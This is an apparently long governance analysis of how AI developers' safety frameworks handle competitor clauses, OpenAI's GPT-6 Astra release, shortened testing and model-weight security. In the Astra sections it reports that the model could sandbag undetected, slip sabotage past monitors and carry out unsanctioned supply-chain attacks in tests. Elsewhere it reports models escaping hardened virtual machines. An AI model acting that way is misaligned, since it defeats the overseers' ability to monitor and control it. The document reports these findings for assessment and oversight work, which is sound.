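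Williams and Freund were critical at first but became more favourable as they studied the details. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the pledge and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the pledge but use the exception, which would tempt it to argue that its added risk was small even when it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and report more about its risks. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely.

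They still had several objections. A pause would show the world that a company considered the danger serious, and a report in which the company finds the risk unacceptable but defends a release would not have the same effect. Other companies could cite Anthropic's change when weakening their own promises, without adopting its new reports. Anthropic could also have made promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain ability. They also argued that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it.

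The collective action argument is a good reason to have an exception, which Anthropic already had, but a weaker reason to remove the pledge before any rival had created the situation Anthropic feared. To use the old exception, the company would have had to conclude that another developer posed a serious risk and then acknowledge the overall danger. The rewrite let it avoid doing so. The argument from honesty is more convincing, because if Anthropic was not going to pause, customers and regulators are better off knowing. But it also implies that the original pledge deserved less trust than it received, so an assessor should discount similar pledges from other developers until one of them has given up something significant to keep one.

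### Clauses that pull safeguards up

A competitor clause can also require a developer to do more. Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy has three such commitments. Two apply only to "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that coincide with a doubling of the pace of AI progress.

| Clause | Direction | Evidence that would trigger it | What follows |
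|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, marginal risk | Down | Rigorous confirmation that one rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements, on its other three conditions |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Down | Publicly available models with similar abilities and weaker security | It may adjust its security level |
| Anthropic, marginal risk | Down | High risk across the industry, and a case for proceeding that rests partly on comparison with rivals | It may proceed but must publish the comparison |
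| Anthropic, in the lead | Up | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | It delays as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| Anthropic, careful competitors | Up | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | It matches or exceeds their protection and delays until it can |
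| Anthropic, better safeguard elsewhere | Up | Strong evidence that a rival has a significantly better measure at a cost Anthropic could match | It makes a significant effort to catch up, but need not delay |

A single careless rival can trigger the clause that lets OpenAI loosen its requirements. Anthropic's two duties to delay apply only if no competitor is close, or if every competitor at that level is careful. A competitive market is much more likely to meet OpenAI's condition than Anthropic's.

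Suppose three companies are about to build highly capable models, and two of them have excellent safeguards while the third has almost none. Anthropic would not be clearly in the lead, and not all its competitors would be careful, so neither of its duties to delay would apply. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its commitments don't cover. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies.

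The commitment to catch up with a rival's better safeguard is weaker as written but more likely to matter soon, because it does not depend on a highly capable model and a single rival can trigger it. An outsider could help by publishing evidence that some developer's filter works much better than Anthropic's and costs no more. Williams and Freund encourage other companies to copy this commitment.

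Anthropic's downward clause is now in its rules for Risk Reports. If Anthropic thinks that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with rivals, it must publish extra analysis. The analysis must cover how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, the expected benefits of continuing, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. The rule makes Anthropic disclose its reasoning but does not require it to stay safer than any competitor.

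### Three questions for a developer that points to a rival

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI break the case for lowering safeguards into three claims. They note that companies' frameworks don't explain how the companies would establish any of these claims. An assessor can ask about each claim in turn and reject the case as soon as one fails.

The danger in judging whether a rival's model has passed the threshold is overestimating it, because that makes lower safeguards look harmless. Companies struggle to evaluate their own models, and they know much less about their rivals' models. A rival's published scores may come from different tests or may overstate the model's abilities, as DeepSeek's did for V4 Pro.

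Good evidence would come from one tester running the same dangerous-capability tests on both models, with refusals removed. Anyone with enough computing power can do this for an open-weight model. For a closed model, the rival has to cooperate, which has occasionally happened. A developer that offers only a comparison of system cards has not rigorously confirmed anything.

**A rival's safeguards may look weaker than they are.** Companies keep some safeguards secret for commercial or security reasons, and a tester who sends questions to a model won't see all of them. Two companies may also achieve the same protection with quite different methods. Williams and colleagues add that developers seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well even their own safeguards work.

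Published descriptions can also overstate a developer's safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. A competitor that tested only Anthropic's public products would not have noticed.

An assessor should ask for tests that attack both companies' products as customers use them, and for how often the attacks succeed. The comparison is much easier with open weights.

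The claim that copying the rival would leave the total risk unchanged is the hardest to support, and whether it is true depends on the kind of harm.

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions that would have to hold:

- Attackers know about the riskier model. Many may know only the famous ones.
- They can switch to it easily. An open model can require hardware and skills that a paid service does not.
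- They gain nothing by using both models together. The authors think this condition is unlikely to hold, since one model may be good at a part of the task that the other does badly.

Accidents are different because they can happen without an attacker. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice or encourages a suicidal user, the number of victims depends largely on how many people use it, and the existence of a worse chatbot elsewhere doesn't help those victims.

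Suppose that a rival's weak safeguards lead to one case of serious harm per ten million users each year. The rival has 1 million users, so it causes one case a decade on average. If a firm with 100 million users copies those safeguards, it can truthfully say that it is no more dangerous per user than its rival, but it will cause an average of 10 cases a year.

The increase in the total depends on how effective the firm's abandoned safeguards were. If they had prevented nine cases out of ten, the firm would go from 1 case a year to 10, and the total for the two companies would rise from 1.1 to 10.1, roughly nine times as many. An insurer should therefore ask for a total across all users, since a rate per user hides the difference.

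The risk of losing control adds up in a similar way. Williams and colleagues imagine a model with a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the risks are independent, a second such model would nearly double the chance that at least one escapes. The models might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

The case for lowering safeguards is strongest when the harm is deliberate, the attackers are well informed, and an equally capable model is free to download. Even then, the developer has to name the safeguard that has become useless. A rival's bad record on cyberattacks does not justify relaxing a biology filter, so OpenAI's clause rightly limits any change to the area concerned.

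### How small increases accumulate

A slow decline in safety standards would be harder to notice than a sudden collapse, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned of "risk creep".

Suppose, for illustration, that developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts 5% more risk than the last one did. After ten releases, the risk has risen by about 63% (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although no developer accepted an increase of more than 5%. After fifteen, it has more than doubled. If the six companies that Williams and colleagues identified each made one such release a year, ten releases would take 20 months.

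The 5% figure is invented, and nobody can measure catastrophic risk that precisely. This imprecision makes the problem worse, because nobody will respond to an increase too small to detect. Biased judgment could produce the same drift without anyone choosing it. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safeguards and underrate their competitors'. Two companies could then both lower their protections while each believed it was still the more careful one.

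A fixed baseline prevents this kind of drift. If every developer had to stay within 5% of the original level, the tenth developer would have no more room than the first. The fixed baselines in OpenAI's and Anthropic's biology thresholds work this way, but they only determine whether a model is dangerous. A developer can use a fixed baseline there and still take its rivals into account when deciding how much protection to provide.

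Other industries rarely let a company excuse itself by pointing to a worse competitor. One principle in European transport regulation requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues doubt that an airline could persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures because another had killed more passengers. They find a closer parallel in biosecurity research, where one more laboratory working with a widely studied virus may add little risk, although those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight.

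A developer that lowers its safeguards may also increase its legal exposure. Introducing a safeguard shows that the developer foresaw the harm, so it would struggle to claim otherwise after removing the safeguard. Arguing that "they would have got it elsewhere" would not always be a defence either. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to a worker who develops cancer after exposure at several asbestos mines, where some courts would hold each mine liable even though precautions at one would not have prevented the illness. They present this as a possibility, not a full legal analysis, but a board should get advice on it before approving a change.

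### Whether anyone has used a clause

As of early December 2026, no developer was known to have announced that it had lowered its safeguards because of a competitor clause. This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not used its main clause, since the company promised to acknowledge any use of it. It is weak evidence about Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, whose thresholds can change without an announcement, and about the comparisons that OpenAI's advisory group makes in its ordinary reviews.

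Anthropic's position is harder to establish. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's August report covers both absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist, but including the comparison doesn't necessarily mean Anthropic relied on it. Anthropic also rated the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, which suggests that it didn't need its rivals' conduct to justify that part of its case. An assessor can ask whether the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to approve the report, as they must when it relies heavily on such comparisons.

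OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to use its clause in August 2026, when GLM-5.3's weights became public while OpenAI was preparing its own Astra model. It took more precautions instead, pausing one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy and keeping its largest planned run of that kind on hold. After rating Astra Critical for cyberattacks, OpenAI said the model needed stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release on 3 September, says the company significantly strengthened its protections against harmful hacking.

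Applying the three questions shows why GLM-5.3 would have been a poor excuse for weakening Astra's safeguards. GLM-5.3 was plausibly capable enough to count as High, and anyone could test that. Anthropic's researchers found that its safeguards were clearly weaker. But it was still months behind the best closed models at hacking. Weaker safeguards on Astra would have given attackers abilities that GLM-5.3 did not, so the total risk would have risen.

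OpenAI's wording does not directly rule out such a mismatch. A rival's High model can trigger the clause even if OpenAI's own model is Critical, and only the condition about overall risk could then prevent OpenAI from relying on it.

The answer would be much less clear-cut for an older closed model with about the same hacking ability as GLM-5.3. A developer could argue that its filters on that model now inconvenience defenders and stop few determined attackers. Some attackers would still find the closed service easier to use, so the developer would need evidence about which attackers switch to the open model. An assessor should check the safeguards on older models as well as new ones, and ask what has changed since an open model matched their abilities.

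## Judging a release decision made under competitive pressure

A developer can give way to a rival without ever invoking a competitor clause. It can cut a test short, fix a launch date before the results are in, or offer a model to everyone when it had planned to start with a few partners. Companies rarely announce such choices, so an assessor has to reconstruct them from dates and documents:

1. What did the framework require? Use the version in force on the day, and write down the duty before looking at what the company did.
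2. When did the tests take place, and did they cover the version that the company released?
3. What did they show about the model's abilities, and separately about its safeguards?
4. Who approved the release, and could that person or group have refused?
5. Which form did the release take: internal use only, selected partners, a paid interface, or everyone? One model can have several forms at once, with different safeguards.
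6. What did rivals do in the same weeks?

This procedure most often goes wrong at the last step. Frontier developers release models so often that almost every launch comes shortly after somebody else's. To show that a rival changed a decision, an assessor needs evidence that the developer had a plan before the rival acted and departed from it afterwards. Good evidence would be an internal schedule, a statement by the person who decided, or a test that the developer planned and then skipped. Without something like that, an assessor can say only that the timing is consistent with pressure.

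### Astra from first warning to release

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model is Critical for hacking if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

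OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had voluntarily told the US administration about the delay. Axios thought this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing its own model over concerns about hacking.

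OpenAI added on 18 August that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The new monitoring had a computing overhead of roughly 20%. After the most serious kind of alarm, staff had 30 minutes to establish that it was false. If they couldn't, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

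OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

The two-week pause is weaker evidence about the framework than it seems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) connected it to the company's commitment to stop development at the Critical level, and noted that OpenAI had never paused development over safety before. But OpenAI later wrote that the two weeks followed the July incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its posts give no start date, so outsiders can't tell how much of the pause came after the finding about Astra. The delay to Astra's other work and to its release is more clearly linked to the threshold.

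### Setting each step against the framework

| Framework text | What OpenAI did | Did it comply? |
|---|---|---|
| Start work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls within a day of its finding | Yes |
| At Critical, halt further development until OpenAI has specified standards for safeguards and security that would be adequate | Paused Astra work that fell short of the new controls and delayed larger runs, but continued smaller-scale training | Depends on the reading |
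| At Critical, sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whatever the release plans | Added isolation, encryption, monitoring, and alignment tests that a version must pass before internal use | Plausibly, but the text sets no level to check against |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework before any model reaches Critical | Announced a revision on 18 August, then rated Astra under the old text | No, though this was only an expectation |
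| The Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides | Both did so before the public launch | Yes |
| Publish the tests and the reasons for a major release | Published a system card on release day | Yes |

On a generous reading of the second row, OpenAI never had to halt anything. The duty to halt applies to a Critical model, and until 1 September OpenAI only suspected it had one. By the time it was sure, it had controls it considered adequate.

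A stricter reader would answer that Astra's abilities did not depend on when OpenAI became sure of them. If the model was Critical in early August, all further development should have stopped until OpenAI had written down what a Critical standard required. OpenAI's framework lists security controls for High models but not for Critical ones, so the company had to work out that standard after the model existed.

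A dated Critical standard could largely settle the matter. OpenAI has a good claim to have met the duty if it wrote the standard before resuming the paused work, but the duty had little effect if OpenAI wrote the standard afterwards to describe what it had already done. On 28 September, according to *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the safety documents it wants before large training runs.

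### What the tests showed

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but mixed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser's protections and run its own commands. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they told Astra to adapt the attack to the official version, which took 12 more hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

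A perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of 41 known browser flaws, is much weaker evidence because the flaws may have appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but exploited another that had appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a version with 20 newer flaws, and on that version Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

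OpenAI could have used results from Irregular, the outside security firm, to argue for a lower rating. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 tasks on real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a rise from 14% to 63% on easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. But neither model solved any of the seven hardest tasks, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the Critical threshold concerns hardened targets, OpenAI had a respectable case for keeping Astra at High, which carries lighter duties. Its choice of the stricter rating is probably better evidence that commercial pressure did not control the decision than the two-week pause is, because outsiders would have struggled to prove a lenient rating wrong at the time.

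The evidence on safeguards comes mostly from OpenAI. With the production filters off, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used known tricks, compared with 59% for Sol. This comparison favors Astra because OpenAI generated the tricks by attacking its older models. Four outside firms, which could see how each layer of the filters responded, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI found new jailbreaks in its own searches and says it took measures against them.

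OpenAI also disclosed a potentially embarrassing weakness in Astra. The model had more control than Sol over its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of trouble. When testers told it to, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes get sabotage past the internal monitors. OpenAI released Astra anyway, relying mainly on evidence that it breaks safety rules less often than Sol when nobody asks it to.

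That evidence soon became less clear. In one of OpenAI's tests, which gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time and Astra never did. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that the target depends on.) Both results may be right, since the tests differ, but a customer who bought access in early September had only OpenAI's reassuring result. OpenAI had revised the system card on 9 September to stress that a lack of failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable elsewhere. The revision could be a sign of a hurried launch or just normal upkeep of a very long document.

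### Who approved it and who got it

OpenAI's leadership approved the launch after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, which had an internal report on the safeguards. An assessor should ask when the group made that recommendation, whether anyone dissented, and whether the board's safety committee saw the case before 3 September. The recommendation is weaker evidence that the safeguards were adequate if the group made it after the company had chosen a launch date.

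OpenAI released Astra in stages. A small group inside the company used it before it became widely available to staff as a coding agent. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders would get it first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days".

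The stages also differed in what the model would do. With the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of test tasks that asked it to build a working demonstration of an attack. With Daybreak Blue, a looser setting for vetted defenders, it completed 92%. The model still has this ability, and the safeguards have to keep blocking its use, so the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) overstates things a little when it says the public got Astra "minus the part that had earned it the rating".

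An assessor should also ask which interface a customer will use. OpenAI's new monitor for unauthorised actions does not cover Astra in the older Chat Completions programming interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through a newer interface, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the work.

A staged release protects people only if the developer learns something at one stage that could delay the next. A few days is long enough to discover that a filter blocks too much legitimate work, but probably too short to discover a patient attacker. The long-lasting restriction on advanced hacking probably matters more than the short head start for Daybreak organisations.

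### What rivals did that August

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*, citing The Verge, listed reasons for OpenAI to hurry, namely a possible stock market flotation and growing competition from Anthropic, Chinese laboratories and open-weight models. Anthropic did not join the pause and said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were slowing some releases or limiting them to selected partners at first, but Axios observed that neither was stopping.

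On 25 August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. OpenAI restarted its large training run three days later and released Astra nine days later. No public evidence shows that GLM-5.3 changed either date. OpenAI said it restarted the run because its new safety and security requirements were in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

An assessor with access to the company could check this by comparing the list of requirements as it stood on 18 August with the controls running on 28 August. A requirement that disappeared in between would be a bad sign. On 23 October, *Securing our frontier model training environment* reported that OpenAI's own models, acting as attackers, had escaped hardened virtual machines and found new routes to the internet. It would also help to know when OpenAI fixed the flaws that allowed this. If they were still open on 28 August, the run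 restarted too early.

### What the December results add

On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on a hacking test much harder than any the institute had used before. Zero Energy is a simulated company network that follows many good security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

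| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The institute said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. In September, the best argument against the rating was that Irregular had seen no success on a fully hardened target, so the institute's conclusion makes OpenAI's choice look sound.

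The results don't show whether Astra was safe to release to the public, because the institute switched off the safeguards OpenAI relied on to justify the release. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

According to Constantin, the institute ran its GPT-6.2 Astra tests between 10 and 13 November, on a version that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI launched the model about five days later, which left little time to respond to a bad result. An assessor should also ask what OpenAI would have done if the tests had revealed a problem with the safeguards planned for launch.

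### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for hacking, so the restriction seems to have been voluntary, and no published rule determined when Anthropic should lift it or what evidence it would need first.

OpenAI soon followed Mythos with GPT-5.4-Cyber, a modified model available only to vetted experts. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* presented the release as part of OpenAI's growing competition with Anthropic. The timing suggests that Mythos may have prompted it, but OpenAI had been treating models as High capability for hacking since February and may already have planned a restricted version.

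By 30 April another OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, had caught up with Mythos on some measures. Digital Today reports that it averaged 71.4% on the UK institute's hardest set of hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, a gap too small to show much about which was better. GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete one of the institute's two simulated network attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A newer version of Mythos then moved ahead on the simulations by becoming the first model to complete both, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

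How long the restriction kept the ability scarce depends on whether filtered models count. They matter to an investor assessing what Anthropic gave up, and GPT-5.5 shows that a competitor could sell a filtered model of similar strength within weeks. The more important date for a regulator is when attackers could get the ability without effective filters, which was late August, when GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building complete attacks.

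Anthropic gave up little by restricting Mythos in April if it lacked the computing power to sell the model widely. Before crediting the company with a sacrifice, an assessor should ask whether it had enough computing power, and at what price it could have sold the model.

By September, it had become normal to restrict access to models' most capable hacking configurations. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google, like OpenAI, put theirs behind separate access tiers. At least where hacking was concerned, competing companies had become more cautious about how they released models.

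### Does rivalry shorten testing?

The concern that competition cuts safety testing short predates the current frameworks. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed its safety tests for GPT-4o into about a week to meet a launch date that May.

The most direct evidence is an April 2025 Financial Times report based on eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing. It said that staff and outside groups had recently been given only days to test new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. The sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

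OpenAI's reply has some support in the framework it published that month. OpenAI wrote that it could now improve and release models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. Every model the framework covers must go through these tests, while slower work, such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts, happens when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it. Automation can save weeks without losing anything on questions that a computer can mark. It is less useful when testers don't yet know what they are looking for, and one person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. The reduction in time is well documented, since OpenAI did not deny it. It is less certain how much the quality of testing suffered and how much of the change was due to rivals.

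Missing system cards are easier to verify:

| Model, 2025 | First public access | System card or equivalent | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Deep Research | 2 February | 25 February | 23 days |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March | 16 April | 22 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April | None | – |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July | 20 August | 42 days |

Google described the early Gemini release as experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a separate card. A late card does not prove that testing was late or shortened, because a company may finish its tests and then take weeks to write them up. The delay still does harm, because nobody outside the company can check its reasoning during the weeks when many people start using the model.

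DeepSeek's R1, the most cited case, shows how easily the timing of a release can mislead. The Chinese company released this cheap and capable model on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said on 17 January that outside safety testers had examined o3-mini and that it would ship in about two weeks. A week after R1's release, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". His statement is good evidence that a rival affected OpenAI's plans, but it doesn't identify a model that OpenAI tested less as a result, and o3-mini is unlikely to be one.

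### When caution pays

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly to do more safety testing and partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the early consumer market. For a board under pressure to launch, this is the natural example of what a developer can lose by delaying.

Anthropic's early delay did not shut it out of the market. By mid-2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic had 32% of the business market for language models and OpenAI had 25%. A reputation for care may have helped Anthropic with business customers. But Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and its survey found that buyers cared most about how well models performed. The figures don't show how many customers chose Anthropic for its safety record and how many chose it because Claude was good at writing code.

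More specifically, caution can attract business through restricted releases. A bank or a security company may value early access to a powerful model that its attackers cannot use, and Mythos and Daybreak both offer something like that. OpenAI also seems to have stayed in the market despite launching Astra more slowly, since it was selling a stronger successor by November. None of this shows that customers chose either company because it waited.

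Large customers can strengthen the incentive to document testing before release. Their purchasing contracts can state that they will not move to a new model until the developer has published its system card, named the version it tested and given the dates of the tests. A developer that skipped those steps to release two weeks before a rival would then gain nothing from those customers.

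## Judging how well a developer protects its models from theft and copying

A thief who took the weights of OpenAI's Astra could get around every safeguard on the product. The result would be much like an open-weight release, except that OpenAI would not have chosen it and might not know about it.

Theft also saves the thief most of the cost of having such a model, because the thief pays only to run it. RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

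A thief that is a year behind a developer gains a year by stealing its model, so a developer that pulls ahead of its rivals needs better security just to keep its risk of theft from rising. Theft can also defeat the purpose of promises that depend on a lead. Anthropic has said it will delay highly capable models in some circumstances while it is clearly ahead, but a rival that had secretly taken its weights would already have caught up.

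### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government, and defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Individual professional hackers, and capable groups on low-priority jobs |
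| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Operations that a top cyber power can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of targets that such a state cares about most |

RAND defines the first four levels as systems that can "likely" stop the attacker, but SL5 only as a system that someone could plausibly claim would do so. RAND thought nobody could reach SL5 in 2024. A first version of a detailed standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in May 2026.

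RAND also lists minimum measures for each level but warns that the lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state. A developer that says it has "implemented SL3" may therefore mean only that it has completed a list. It is more informative to know whether outside testers acting as an SL3 attacker broke in. Strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another, so an assessor should ask about the weakest part.

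Google DeepMind comes closest to adopting RAND's scale. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google's September 2025 framework calls for security generally in line with SL2, SL3 or SL4, depending on the model's abilities, but doesn't specify the measures because the company expects them to change. In 2026 Google raised its requirement for three types of dangerous capability to what Rijo reported as level 2+.

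Anthropic's current protections target sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state. That sounds like RAND's security level 3 (SL3), except that Anthropic excludes some insiders. For its higher thresholds, Anthropic recommends that the industry meet roughly SL4 but doesn't promise to do so itself. OpenAI's framework gives examples of security controls for models it rates High, but doesn't tie them to a RAND level.

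METR found measures for protecting model weights in eleven of twelve frameworks, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Including such measures is an easy standard to meet, because a framework can discuss security without specifying which attackers it is meant to keep out.

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published no framework by late 2025, so there was no security level to quote for them. Security matters less for a developer that publishes its weights, but it still matters before publication. For example, a theft during the eleven days when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 would have defeated the purpose of the delay.

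### Reading the exclusions

The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to name the attackers their security is meant to stop. Most of the information in such a statement is in what it leaves out. An assessor should ask:

1. Which attackers are out of scope, and does the exclusion depend on their skill, their employer or their access?
2. Do contractors, cloud providers and the developer's own AI agents count as insiders? OpenAI's models have already escaped hardened virtual machines in its own tests.
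3. Does the promise cover every copy of the weights, including those that researchers use and those on a partner's servers?
4. Does it cover only the weights, or research know-how as well? RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that some know-how can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A developer could protect its weights perfectly and still lose its lead.

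### Anthropic's change of 14 May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the first time it had applied this stricter set of protections. Eight days earlier, it had narrowed the standard's security requirements.

ASL-3 requires Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Anthropic listed these attackers as hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excluded states that specifically target the company, as well as about ten other groups with state-level resources. Until 14 May, the only insiders it explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state, but the new version excluded all "sophisticated insiders".

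The word "sophisticated" is misleading because it refers to access, not skill. A sophisticated insider is anyone who has standing access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An engineer who can ask for an hour on those systems qualifies, even with no talent for theft. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. The promise covers basic insiders, who would find it hardest to steal the weights, but excludes the employees who could do so most easily.

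Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two dangers that could trigger ASL-3:

- **Weapons.** The company was worried about large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought a jailbreak that works reliably was a likelier cause than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk.
- **Automated AI research.** Here the main danger was sabotage by the AI system itself inside the company, which does not require anyone to steal anything.

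The first reason has merit, because a jailbreak can spread across the internet in a day, while an employee who steals weights risks prison and then needs expensive hardware. But stealing the weights gives an attacker more than a jailbreak does. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Opus 4, says stolen weights would allow the "persistent and unfettered access" that its weapons scenario depends on. A thief might also take the model for commercial reasons and then lose control of it, so the number of people who want a weapon is a poor guide to how many want the weights.

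The second reason is weaker, because a model that can do the work of a junior AI researcher is what a rival developer would want to steal, and a less careful rival could use it to speed up its own dangerous work. ASL-3 security also had to be enough for every model up to the next threshold, by which point the weights would be worth much more.

Excluding insiders also weakens protection against outsiders. The ASL-3 promise still covered criminal groups after 14 May, but attackers commonly reach something valuable through the account or computer of an employee who has access to it. RAND says in its description of SL3 that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who pose as them. Since SL3 includes protection against disgruntled employees, the revised promise falls somewhere between SL2 and SL3.

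The timing raises the suspicion that Anthropic did not meet the old standard and changed it to avoid a breach. No public evidence proves this. The policy allowed temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, and Anthropic may have used them. Someone with access to the company could find out by reading its last security assessment before the change.

Anthropic's protection was probably better than it had promised. Any employee who needed access to the weights had to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically. Anthropic had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, though it called these limits preliminary. Because the weights are very large, a low enough limit would make it hard for anyone, including an insider, to remove them before the company noticed.

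The current policy's promise to keep up the ASL-3 protections covers "a number of noteworthy security controls" that it doesn't list. The policy addresses insiders again at its threshold for automated AI research, but only by recommending to the industry that even malicious employees with the highest level of access, up to the chief executive, should not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe.

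### Who counts as an insider

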